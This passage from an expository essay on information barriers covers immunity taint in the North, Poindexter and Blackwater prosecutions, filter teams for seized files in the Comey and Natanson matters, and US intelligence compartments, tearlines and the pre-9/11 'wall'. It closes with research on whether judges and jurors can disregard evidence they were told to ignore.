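The Justice Department's three steps cover what prosecutors know, but a trial also depends on what witnesses know. The prosecution of Oliver North failed because of this difference. North was a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, in which the US government secretly sold arms to Iran and some of the proceeds went to rebels in Nicaragua. In January 1987, Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating possible crimes, warned Congress that immunity could create "insurmountable" barriers to a prosecution. That July, Congress compelled North to testify under immunity, and he spoke for six days, live on national television and radio.

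Walsh's staff had identified all their main witnesses before Congress immunized anyone, and they documented their independent leads to every significant witness. The grand jury was in recess while North testified, and its members were told repeatedly to avoid the coverage. A jury convicted North on three counts in May 1989. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Walsh's staff had no significant exposure to the testimony.

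The appeals court vacated the convictions anyway, because many of the witnesses had heard or read North's compelled testimony, and some had apparently immersed themselves in it. The trial judge had thought this harmless as long as they told the truth. He also thought its influence on them impossible to trace, since a memory may be "stirred by a shaggy dog or a broken promise". The appeals judges imagined a witness who has completely forgotten an event, remembers it while listening from the gallery to the defendant's compelled testimony, and then testifies against him. Even if her account is true, the prosecution has used his words to obtain it.

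Walsh asked the court to reconsider, arguing that if the prosecutors were free of taint, their evidence must be too. In a second *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the court replied that, under that rule, a witness's own lawyer could coach the witness using the compelled testimony, and the government would benefit without having done anything. The harm to the defendant is the same whoever lets the information through. Walsh had put what banks call a wall around his own office, but the testimony still reached the courtroom through witnesses.

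The court told the trial judge to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Prosecutors could satisfy him by showing that a witness had never come across North's testimony, or that they had recorded ("canned") the witness's account before the broadcast. This applies the logic of the signed memorandum to witnesses' memories as well as the prosecutors' files.

Chief Judge Wald dissented. She argued that a prosecutor can control his staff's exposure but not his witnesses', and that a hostile witness could watch the broadcast to ruin the case. The majority answered that prosecutors should record such a witness's testimony first. It also foresaw that some witnesses might honestly be unable to say how much North's testimony had affected them. Their uncertainty would hurt the government, which had the burden of proof.

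The trial judge had tried a simpler remedy, telling witnesses to testify only from personal knowledge. According to *Part X* of Walsh's final report, the appeals court accepted North's argument that witnesses could not filter their answers this way.

Prosecutors have to show only that each witness was more likely than not unaffected. Suppose ten witnesses each have an independent 90% chance of being unaffected. Each would pass the test, but the chance that all ten are unaffected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The House of Lords, which rejected KPMG's wall because a real risk remained, is unlikely to have accepted those odds. Walsh failed even the easier test because, in the D.C. Circuit's view, he had offered no evidence on the question.

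One of Walsh's witnesses was Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, who had asked to testify to Congress again to respond to North. In 1991 McFarlane told the trial judge that North's testimony had influenced his own, and Walsh dropped the case. An appeals court reversed all five convictions of North's superior, John Poindexter, for the same reason. Judge Ginsburg wrote in *United States v. Poindexter* that Walsh had not shown that Poindexter's compelled testimony played no part in his trial.

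The government can meet this burden. In *United States v. Romano*, a 1978 appeal, the trial judge had held a three-day hearing and found that the government's sources were completely independent of the defendant's immunized testimony to the Senate.

### How far taint spreads

Publicity would make many prosecutions hopeless if a single newspaper article could taint everything a reader later said. The D.C. Circuit set limits on this kind of taint in a case about a shooting in Baghdad in September 2007 that killed 14 Iraqi civilians and wounded 20. The US State Department questioned all 19 members of a team from the security company Blackwater within hours. Two days later it took sworn statements from them on a form that promised not to use what they said against them in a criminal case. ABC News obtained the statements, and the prosecution's main witnesses among the guards read the news reports.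 A trial judge found the evidence tainted and dismissed the charges against five of their colleagues.

Judge Williams (2011), in *United States of America v. Paul Alvin Slough, et al*, held that the trial judge had excluded too much evidence. The trial judge had treated each witness's evidence as a whole, when he should have separated the parts that the compelled statements could have influenced from the parts they could not. If a guard had read a colleague's statement, prosecutors could still use his memories of things that were not in it, unless the statement had prompted him to speak.

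Some information had also reached the witnesses from more than one source. News reports cited the compelled statements for the claim that the convoy had come under attack, but they also quoted Blackwater's representatives making the same claim. A witness who addressed it might therefore not have relied on the defendants' statements. Williams remarked that when armed guards shoot people in a crowd, "it doesn't take Hercule Poirot" to wonder what the crowd was doing.

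He thought the court had to ask whether the government would have obtained the evidence without the compelled statement. If so, the government could use it, even if the statement was one of its causes, because immunity should leave both sides roughly where silence would have left them. The court also had to consider each defendant separately, since one guard's statement might taint the evidence against him but not the evidence against another.

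This is looser than noninterference, which would count any influence on the decision to charge as a leak. The trial judge had also found that compelled statements influenced the decision to charge two of the guards. The D.C. Circuit had to assume that he was right, but it allowed the charges anyway. Williams acknowledged that prosecutors could prevent this influence with an internal barrier and some extra staff, but he did not want courts to supervise how prosecutors make up their minds.

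The 2011 ruling in Slough gave prosecutors a chance to rebuild their case from evidence that would have existed anyway. They later obtained a new indictment, and in 2014 a jury convicted three of the four guards covered by the ruling. President Trump pardoned the three in 2020.

### Who reads the seized files first

With compelled testimony, everyone knows which words the prosecution must avoid, but when agents seize a computer, someone has to read the files to find out which ones prosecutors may see. Some might be privileged messages to a lawyer, which the prosecution may not read without the client's consent. Thousands of others might have nothing to do with the warrant.

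The Justice Department usually uses a filter team to keep a prosecution free of evidence it may not use. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these teams as made up of prosecutors and agents from outside the investigation. Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2022), notes that courts did little to police them until recently.

The government defended the practice after FBI agents investigating a leak seized two laptops, a phone and other devices from Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, in January 2026. *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, records the government's argument that a warrant to search a computer lets agents open each file at least briefly to see whether it is relevant. The government argued that sorting the files is therefore part of the search and belongs to the executive,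 and that a judge who did the sorting would be taking part in the search.

The government also claimed that a judge would make mistakes that its own specialists would not. Suppose Natanson had emailed her editor a few sentences from an unnamed source. A judge might not recognize them as classified, and might return them to her. Letting the court handle the files would also create another opportunity for leaks.

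The objection to filter teams is that they work for the prosecution, which loses a possible lead when they wrongly withhold a harmless letter but gains information when they wrongly release a privileged one. Prosecutors can't unread that letter, and the defendant may never find out that they saw it. Even a conscientious team that tries to avoid both mistakes therefore has an incentive to release too much.

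This objection prevailed in 2019, after agents searched a law firm in Baltimore. In *United States v. Under Seal*, Judge King (2019) wrote for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a lower judge, after hearing only from the government, had wrongly let a team of federal agents and prosecutors inspect the firm's files. According to Georgetown Law's *Document Links*, the lower judge erred by giving the executive a job that belongs to judges, approving the arrangement before the search, and disregarding the principles that protect lawyers' dealings with their clients. Fewer than 1% of the seized records were relevant to the warrant, so the team would have been reading mostly about other people's affairs. The Fourth Circuit wanted a judge, or an outsider appointed by the court, to sort the files.

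### Comey and Natanson

The next dispute was about a filter that was applied too late. In September 2025 a grand jury in Virginia indicted James Comey, a former FBI director, on charges of making a false statement to Congress and obstructing it. The prosecution relied heavily on messages between Comey and his friend Daniel Richman, a law professor who had become his lawyer in 2017. The FBI had seized Richman's data under warrants from 2019 and 2020, in a leak investigation that ended without charges.

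That earlier investigation had a kind of filter, in that Richman and his university could remove privileged material before investigators read the rest. But nobody consulted Comey, even though the privilege in his conversations with his lawyer belonged to him. Parloff (2025), in *Trial Dispatch*, describes a hearing at which a prosecutor argued that Richman had been able to protect his former client's interests. The magistrate judge, William Fitzpatrick, later called that idea "entirely unreasonable", because Richman was himself under investigation and had his own lawyer.

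The U.S. District Court's *United States of America v. James B. Comey, Jr* sets out what happened next:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | An FBI agent searches Richman's old data for conversations with Comey, without a new warrant. The deadline for charging Comey is 18 days away. |
| By 25 September | A second agent notices that some messages may be privileged. |
| 25 September | He warns the lead agent and an FBI lawyer, and gives them a "limited overview" of the messages. The lead agent then testifies to the grand jury as its only witness. |
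| 13 October | The government asks a court to approve a filter team. |

The government said the agent who noticed the problem had stopped reading and reported it. It also pointed out that Richman appeared in the messages under the name "Michael Garcia", so the agent did not at first realize that he was reading a conversation with a lawyer. That may excuse the agent, but it doesn't explain why he described the messages to the one colleague who was about to testify.

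Fitzpatrick read the grand jury record and saw nothing he immediately recognized as privileged. He was still concerned that the privileged messages might have shaped how the government presented its case, which would be a derivative use. In November he ordered prosecutors to give the record to Comey's lawyers. He found they had reasonable grounds for a challenge but did not decide whether the challenge was right. Later that month another judge dismissed the indictment because the prosecutor who obtained it had not held her post lawfully, leaving the question of taint unresolved.

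In Natanson's case, the court intervened before anyone had read the files. The Post contacted the government on the day of the search, and a week later asked the court to order the return of her devices. The court told the government not to look at them in the meantime. Natanson had more than 1,200 confidential sources, but the leak investigation concerned a single government contractor. There might be only a handful of relevant documents among more than a thousand that had nothing to do with him.

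The magistrate judge, William Porter, decided to review the files himself. He would not let the Post decide which files to hand over, because the government had a strong interest in recovering classified material, and he would not let a filter team decide either. On 4 May 2026 a more senior judge, Anthony Trenga, upheld Porter's decision. Trenga relied on the Baltimore ruling, the constitutional protection of the press, and a 1980 law that restricts searches of journalists' work.

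Trenga answered the argument about expertise by saying that a neutral reader can get help from both sides. Porter had ordered the government to propose search terms, and it could give the court any confidential ones without showing them to the Post. Natanson and the Post would also help design the review. The government's specialists could tell the judge what to look for without reading Natanson's notes about everyone else.

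### Putting the steps in the right order

An office that plans to search a lawyer's computer can avoid most of these problems by preparing before the search. It writes down the evidence it already has, with dates and sources, and records what its main witnesses remember. It also lists everyone whose privileged messages the computer might contain. In Comey's case, that list would have had to include the lawyer's clients as well as the lawyer whose data the FBI was seizing.

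After the search, the office keeps the files sealed until a judge has heard from both sides about how to sort them. The Fourth Circuit objected to a filter that a judge approved before anyone knew what the agents would seize, so a plan made before the search can't settle everything. The privilege holders then identify what they want to protect, and the judge resolves any disputes before the investigators receive the relevant files. Anyone on the investigation who still sees a privileged message leaves the case without telling colleagues what it said. An office that wants to search the same files years later for a different crime should ask for a new warrant.

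All this takes time, and a judge may sort files more slowly than a well-staffed filter team. In a case like Comey's, with 18 days left to bring charges, there may not be enough time to do it properly. The office may then have to give up either the information or the prosecution, which is much the same choice Congress faced with North.

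## Applying need-to-know rules in intelligence services

Walsh kept North's testimony from his staff so that they could not use it against North. Intelligence services restrict access mainly because anyone who knows a secret can sell it, mention it by accident or reveal it under interrogation. Staff need some information to do their work, so a service tries to ensure that each of them knows only a little. The main drawback is that different offices may hold related facts without anyone connecting them. The American services are a good case study because they publish many of their access rules, and because a public commission examined a disaster in which their barriers played a part.

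### What a reader needs before opening a report

American officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the levels are Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read classified information, a person needs a clearance for its level, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

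An intelligence analyst needs more than a clearance to read a classified document. She also has to meet the need-to-know rule. Whoever holds the document is responsible for checking her identity, her clearance and whether her task requires the document before handing it over. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle an expert on North Korean missiles to browse reports about Venezuelan politics.

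The American government protects its most sensitive secrets with additional compartments, open only to people it has admitted by name or function. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) covers information that needs a formal system of access control and that concerns, or is derived from, intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes.

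ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs* describes control systems, such as the one for human sources, that may be divided into compartments and then sub-compartments. People admitted to a system are not automatically admitted to anything inside it. A program manager decides whether an applicant needs to know, and has five business days to admit her or explain the refusal. Some compartments have a fixed number of places, and others have a "bigot list" of the people or positions allowed in.

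Officials may create a compartment only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules are not enough, or if a statute requires one. They must justify every compartment again each year. Without that review, compartments would probably accumulate, since a manager who closes one takes a risk and gains little.

### One report on its way to the port police

Suppose a clerk in a foreign shipping office secretly works for the CIA. On Tuesday his brother-in-law tells him over dinner that a group plans to hide explosives in a container of frozen fish bound for Baltimore in April. On Thursday the clerk repeats this to his CIA contact in a parked car. Four versions of the information might follow.

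| Version | Readers | What the writer has removed |
|---|---|---|
| The contact's own record | A few people on a bigot list | Nothing |
| Compartmented report | Analysts admitted to the compartment | The clerk's name and job, the brother-in-law and the parked car. The clerk becomes "a source with indirect access whose earlier reports were mostly accurate". |
| Secret report | Cleared analysts elsewhere who need it | The dinner, its date and the description of the clerk's access |
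| Unclassified warning | Port police in Baltimore | Any sign that the information came from a person, or from the CIA. The threat, the port, the month and the method remain. |

The unclassified warning is called a tearline because a reader could once tear the page at a printed line and pass on only the part below it. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires one whenever an unevaluated threat report identifies a place in the United States or a method of attack. The tearline's facts must be consistent with the original report. The writer must also call the source "potentially credible" if the agency has some basis for thinking so, and "undetermined" if it lacks the information to judge.

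If an agency working with the port police asks for more detail about an imminent attack, the CIA must answer within 24 hours and justify any refusal. If the CIA later concludes that the clerk made the story up, it must promptly pass on its revised assessment of his credibility. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) links tearlines to the intelligence reform act of 2004, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

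Removing names may not protect the clerk. When agencies reuse certain older reports, ODNI has them remove direct references to the source and anything else from which a reader could infer it. If only four people knew about the fish, the word "fish" could identify him. The writer might use "refrigerated cargo" instead, but then the police have many more containers to search.

The search can also expose the informer. If the police open one container out of thousands and find the explosives, the group will start looking for whoever told them. Searching every refrigerated container that week would be slower but safer. The British had this problem in the Second World War, when they were reading enemy signals about supply convoys in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a convoy, they sent reconnaissance aircraft over it so the crews would think a pilot had spotted them.

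### Ten compartments and one disloyal member

Intelligence services divide secrets into compartments so that one captured, bribed or careless person can reveal only part of what the service knows. Suppose a service divides its secrets equally among ten compartments, with ten people in each. One disloyal member could then reveal 10% of the secrets, compared with all of them if everyone had full access. Three disloyal members, each equally likely to be in any compartment, would on average reveal 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

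But somebody has to run the computers, and somebody has to compare what is in different compartments. Suppose that five of the hundred staff are administrators who can open all ten compartments and another five are analysts who can open five each. The average loss from one disloyal person, chosen at random, is now

0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 16.5%.

The ten people with wide access account for almost half of that figure. The figure still understates the danger, because a foreign service does not recruit at random. If it can persuade one administrator, it gets the material in every compartment.

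The official rules create several positions of this kind above the wall. Under *Controlled Access Programs*, the senior officials who review compartments can enter all of them unless their chair decides otherwise. They have to pass a lie-detector test and are supposed to learn only what the review requires. Under the same directive, agencies must separate compartments by software instead of physically wherever possible. This is cheaper and makes sharing easier, but whoever maintains the software may be able to bypass the separation. ODNI also has agencies record almost everyone's access in one central database, which guards can use to check visitors but a spy who obtained it could use to identify people to recruit.

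A service can reduce the danger from a disloyal administrator by requiring two administrators to act together. If each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the other, the chance that both are disloyal is one in 10,000. Their independence is doubtful if they are friends or if one routinely approves the other's requests.

### Two leak cases

Nathan Laatsch was supposed to help prevent leaks. He was a computer specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to SC Media's *Former DIA IT specialist pleads guilty to attempting to leak classified information*. Defense Daily reported that President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programs for detecting disloyal insiders.

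According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty to trying to give classified*, Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government in March 2025 to offer secrets, but an FBI agent answered. In April he copied documents by hand from his workstation onto notebook paper, and sometimes carried the notes out in his socks and lunchbox. He then left a thumb drive in a park with nine documents on it, eight of which contained Top Secret compartmented information. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he had sent more than 20 other documents. *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (Gokmen, 2026) gives his sentencing date as 27 January 2027.

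The access rules did not keep Laatsch from the documents, because he had a Top Secret clearance and the government had admitted him to restricted programs. The FBI caught him because it learned of his offer. Security at his workplace may still have limited the damage, since copying by hand into a notebook takes weeks for material that could be downloaded in seconds.

The second case is an accusation that no court has tested. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) quotes an official who alleges that Brinksman "reached far outside his own duties" to obtain secrets and gave them to a romantic partner, who published them online. Brinksman had a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented information. The Straits Times'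 *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026) says the FBI's evidence includes database logs, phone records and badge swipe times, and that investigators matched at least five articles to classified reports.

If the allegation is true, Brinksman had no task that required the reports, so the need-to-know rule forbade him to open them, but he could still do so on the computer. The logs helped investigators build a case only after the articles had appeared. Logging every access at least shows who looked, which Virtu allegedly could not do, but it deters only people who expect someone to read the logs in time.

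### The wall of 1995

The barrier at the centre of the 9/11 inquiry protected suspects, whereas compartments protect secrets from spies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Judges and Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors would use these wiretaps to avoid the ordinary rules. This worry resembles the one about derivative use in criminal trials, but it applied before anyone had collected the evidence.

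In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contact between criminal prosecutors and FBI agents working on intelligence cases. The agents could tell prosecutors what they had found, and were supposed to do so if it pointed to a serious crime. The prosecutors could not direct the agents' surveillance.

The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that officials misunderstood these procedures almost immediately. The Justice Department office that prepared the wiretap applications made itself the only channel for passing information to prosecutors, although Reno's procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if agents bypassed it. The procedures did not restrict contact between FBI agents, but a senior FBI official warned that sharing too much could end a career, and agents on the same squad stopped discussing their cases with each other.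 Many agents came to believe that they could share nothing from the wiretaps with criminal investigators. Some thought the ban covered all intelligence, including reports from the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

### What went unshared in 2001

In January 2000, the CIA tracked a Saudi named Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. It knew that he had an American visa, and by March it also knew that one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. But it did not have either man put on a watchlist until August 2001.

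On 11 June 2001, an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst brought photographs taken in Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. The agents learned Mihdhar's name but not why he mattered. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports about him that carried a warning not to pass them to criminal investigators without permission, and she had not asked for permission. The CIA analyst knew about his visa and did not mention it.

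In late August, another FBI officer worked out that Mihdhar was in the United States. FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find him as an intelligence matter. One of the Cole investigators asked to join the search, and headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases. He replied angrily that someday someone would die, and that the public would not understand why the FBI had held back. The search went to an agent who had never run one like it. On 11 September, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

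The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had been confused about the rules for sharing intelligence. The NSA had already agreed to share its information with the investigators of the USS Cole bombing, who could have looked for Mihdhar as part of their existing case. The Commission thought the FBI might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi with more people and a different approach, but it could not say that this would have stopped the attacks.

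### How much of the blame belongs to the wall

Congress changed the law within weeks. Under the Patriot Act of October 2001, gathering foreign intelligence needed only to be "a significant purpose" of a wiretap, where the 1978 act had called it "the purpose". The law also allowed intelligence officers to coordinate with criminal investigators. In November 2002 a special appeals court, sitting for the first time, ruled that the 1978 act had never required the two groups to be separated.

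John Ashcroft, Janet Reno's successor as attorney general, told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that the wall between criminal investigators and intelligence agents was the greatest structural cause of the failure to prevent the attacks. Jamie Gorelick, Reno's deputy in 1995, correctly replied in the *Washington Post* that Ashcroft's own deputy had reaffirmed the 1995 procedures in August 2001. She was not a neutral party, and her seat on the Commission led some critics to distrust its account.

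A study by Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the Commission's staff, supports a different defence of the wall. She concluded that no legal barrier prevented the Cole investigators from getting the information that summer, and that the people involved failed to see that the restrictions did not apply. Other failures did not involve the wall. The Justice Department's inspector general found that in January 2000 an FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message telling the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. A CIA manager had it held back, and nobody sent it.

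Much of the blame therefore lies with the version of the barrier that staff followed for six years, rather than with the text of the 1995 procedures. An agent who shared too much risked his career, while one who shared too little was unlikely to face any consequences, so it's not surprising that agents erred toward withholding information. Anyone who builds a barrier should expect people to read its rules more broadly than the author intended, and should count the information they withhold among the barrier's drawbacks.

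### Uranium in green water

People inside a compartment can also endanger themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, wanted each worker to know only what his job required. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs, but most of its workers did not know what the uranium was for.

In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a danger that need-to-know rules created at Oak Ridge. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw men wheeling around a tank of green liquid, which was uranium in solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb took and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that water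 slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium atoms, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the uranium would not explode like a bomb.

Feynman went to Oak Ridge and told the officers that Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's workers understood the danger. He thought a list of rules would not be enough, because staff who didn't know the reason for a rule could not apply it to a situation its author had not foreseen. The officers gave way. Feynman told the story thirty years later and probably embellished the dialogue, but the physics is right. Groves's principle failed here even by its own standard, because the workers did need to know about the hazard, and the people deciding what they needed to know did not understand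 it.

At Los Alamos, by contrast, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists from different groups discuss the whole problem together, and they solved it in little more than two years. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb. Strict compartments might have reduced what he could pass on, though not by much, because he worked on that bomb's central problem himself.

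### Letting analysts find what they may not read

More sharing finds more connections and exposes more secrets, but the two do not grow at the same rate. Suppose the signs of an attack are two facts, each equally likely to be in any of the ten compartments. An analyst who can read k of them could betray k/10 of the secrets, and has access to both facts with probability

(k/10)².

An analyst with access to one of the ten compartments has a 1% chance of seeing both facts. With five it is 25%, and with seven about 49%. Going from five to all ten doubles what she could betray but quadruples her chance of seeing both facts. A service may therefore do better with a few analysts who see everything than with many who see half, if it watches those few closely. But access does not guarantee that an analyst will notice anything. The CIA held the main facts about Mihdhar and Hazmi for more than a year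 before anyone put them together.

The Commission's deeper objection was that need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009) is meant to avoid that assumption by requiring each agency to make its reports searchable by cleared staff of other agencies who have a relevant task. The search may return only a pointer showing that a report exists, with enough detail for the analyst to judge whether it is relevant and instructions for requesting it.

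The pointer is a leak by Goguen and Meseguer's standard, but the agency reveals the report's existence on purpose so that the analyst knows to ask for it. If revealing that the report exists would endanger a source, the head of the agency can withhold the pointer, subject to a decision by the director of national intelligence.

When the analyst asks for the full report, the official in charge of it must presume that she needs to know unless he has specific information that she doesn't. He has to weigh the risk to the source against the risk that her analysis will be incomplete or wrong without the report. He can refuse if the risk to the source significantly outweighs her need, or if a law or court order forbids disclosure, but he has to give written reasons, and she can appeal. If the agencies can't settle the dispute, it can go to the director. This makes withholding information visible,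 which it was not in 2001.

If these rules had applied in June 2001, an investigator who searched for Mihdhar's name might have discovered that the CIA held a report about Mihdhar's visa, as long as the investigator's agency had given him access to the search system. But he would have needed to know the name first. Pointers are less useful to an analyst who doesn't yet know what she is looking for, and she may learn little from one that is too vague.

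The wider access depends on audits. ODNI lets agencies limit retrieval of reports to as many people as they can adequately check. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes the rules on pointers, tearlines and compartments, with a notice that the agencies' policies are under review.

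## Asking a person or a model to disregard what it knows

A secret report can't influence an analyst who has never read it. But when the person who has to decide already knows the information and can't be replaced, courts tell that person to disregard it. Researchers now give AI models similar instructions. An instruction to disregard information is a much weaker safeguard than withholding it, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has failed.

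American courts have long had doubts about asking people to disregard what they know. In 1979 Exxon bought Reliance Electric, which made controls for electric motors. Exxon had been developing its own motor controls, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, began proceedings that could force it to sell Reliance's controls business. In the meantime, a judge ordered Exxon to keep that business separate and barred each side from obtaining the other's commercial secrets. Exxon's lawyers complained that they couldn't defend the purchase without some of those secrets. The judge then gave access to Exxon's outside lawyers, but not to two lawyers on its staff.

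Exxon appealed and lost on this point. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Exxon Corporation* (1980), Judge Edwards of the D.C. Circuit accepted the FTC's argument that people find it very hard to keep something they have learned out of their thinking, even when they honestly try. One of the two lawyers had sat on the board of the Exxon company that held the new motor technology. If the FTC won, Exxon and the controls business would become competitors, and both lawyers might advise Exxon on that competition for years.

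The outside lawyers would find the secrets just as hard to forget, but they were less likely to make decisions in which the secrets were useful. In 1984 another appeals court, in *U.S. Steel v. United States*, based a test on that difference. A judge should ask whether a lawyer takes part in competitive decisions, such as setting prices, and should not exclude her merely because she is on a company's staff. Many orders that protect trade secrets in lawsuits now follow this test. They let a lawyer know the secrets on the assumption that she makes no business decisions in which she could use them.

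### What judges did with evidence they had excluded

A judge who hears a case without a jury often has to look at disputed evidence to decide whether the law allows it. If she excludes it, she must then reach a verdict as if she had never seen it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested whether judges can do this. They gave written cases to 265 American judges at five training conferences. For each case, some judges read a version containing information they were supposed to disregard, and others read the same case without it.

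Where the judges had to rule on whether the information was admissible, the right-hand column of the results table covers only those who excluded it. The confession figures come from *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the study.

| Information to disregard | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award $1,396,000 | Average award $612,000 |
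| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2,210,000 |
| A claimant's privileged talk with his lawyer | 55.6% found for the claimant | 29.2% found for the claimant |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% convicted |
| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
| Admissions the government had promised not to use | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months on average |
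| What a police search had turned up | 23.9% found the search justified | 27.7% found the search justified |
| A confession obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% convicted |

A freelancer said that a film studio had promised him over breakfast that he would get a producer's credit. In the privileged conversation, which was recorded, he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the 36 judges who learned this, 24 ruled that the conversation was privileged, and only seven of those 24 found for him.

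That comparison isn't quite fair, because judges who exclude a recording may differ in other ways from judges who admit it. Comparing all the judges who learned what was on it with those who didn't avoids the problem. Of the 36 who learned, 10 (28%) found for the freelancer, compared with 25 of the 45 (56%) who knew nothing about it. In the rape case, 8 of the 48 judges who learned the information convicted (17%), compared with 27 of the 55 who didn't (49%). The information evidently had a large effect, whichever way the judges had ruled on it.

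The sentencing case resembles the immunity cases, since the government had promised a drug offender that it would not use what he told it. Of the 13 judges who learned nothing damaging from his cooperation, 12 gave him 78 months, the shortest sentence in the official range. The researchers excluded the other judge, who went below the range. Another 15 judges learned that he had helped to make methamphetamine and that a 15-year-old girl had tried out the batches. Thirteen of them refused the prosecution's request for a longer range, as the promise required, but only six of those 13 gave him 78 months.

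The judges ruled on written cases, and their decisions had no real consequences. A real trial would give them much more evidence to consider and a stronger reason to be careful. The effect of the fraud convictions was also only marginally significant. But the effects of the recording and the sexual history were large, and a longer trial would not have made the freelancer's admission less important.

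The judges were better at disregarding what a police search had found. An officer outside a rock concert smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine in a parked BMW. Some judges had to decide whether to give him a warrant to search the trunk. Others were told that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and they had to decide whether he had been entitled to search. The two groups gave nearly the same answers.

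The test could have missed a moderate effect. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that they had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only a 21% chance of detecting one of ten points. In 2011 they reported further experiments with about 900 judges, and rulings on searches were again similar whether or not the judges knew the outcome. This may be because judges can compare the officer's reasons with those in earlier cases, without forming an opinion of the suspect. That doesn't explain how judges managed to disregard the confession, which bears directly on guilt. They may take more care when the police have violated a constitutional right.

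A judge can't count on knowing whether she has succeeded in disregarding information. In the recording case, some participants wrote on the questionnaire that they would step aside, and one drew and ticked an extra box for that answer. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges should perhaps step aside even when they feel no influence. A builder should therefore give little weight to a person's assurance that she can ignore something, as the House of Lords did with the sworn statements from KPMG's staff.

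### True information is harder to drop

Researchers have studied jurors far more than judges. Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it supported, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. The remaining effect was small but robust, according to a passage quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025). If a lawyer objects to evidence and the judge admits it, the objection can backfire by drawing attention to the evidence and increasing its influence on jurors.

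The reason a judge gives for excluding evidence seems to affect whether jurors disregard it. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegally obtained. Individual studies have had mixed results on whether reasons help at all. In one study that Wistrich and colleagues describe, mock jurors ignored evidence when the judge called it unreliable, but used the same evidence when the judge excluded it to protect the defendant's rights.

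The jurors in that study behaved sensibly if they wanted to find out what happened, because illegally obtained evidence may help with that and unreliable evidence doesn't. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from their review of the research that people disregard information most successfully when it has lost some or all of its credibility. It also helps if they don't need the information to reach a sound decision, if it isn't vivid or emotional, and if they aren't busy with other mental work.

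This is a problem for using an instruction as a barrier, because barriers mostly protect information that is true and useful. A trader who has heard about a real bid for Company A has no reason to doubt it, and he would want to know about it before placing an order.

Some people overcorrect. In several experiments, mock jurors whom the judge had told to ignore damaging evidence treated the defendant more leniently than jurors who had never heard it. The average over many jurors can therefore look right even when some are too harsh and others too lenient. Overcorrection is also a leak by the strict standard of noninterference, because the verdict still depends on the evidence.

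Better instructions may help somewhat. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* describes a randomized trial of four measures added to the judge's usual instruction. The measures reinforced each other, which suggested using all four together.

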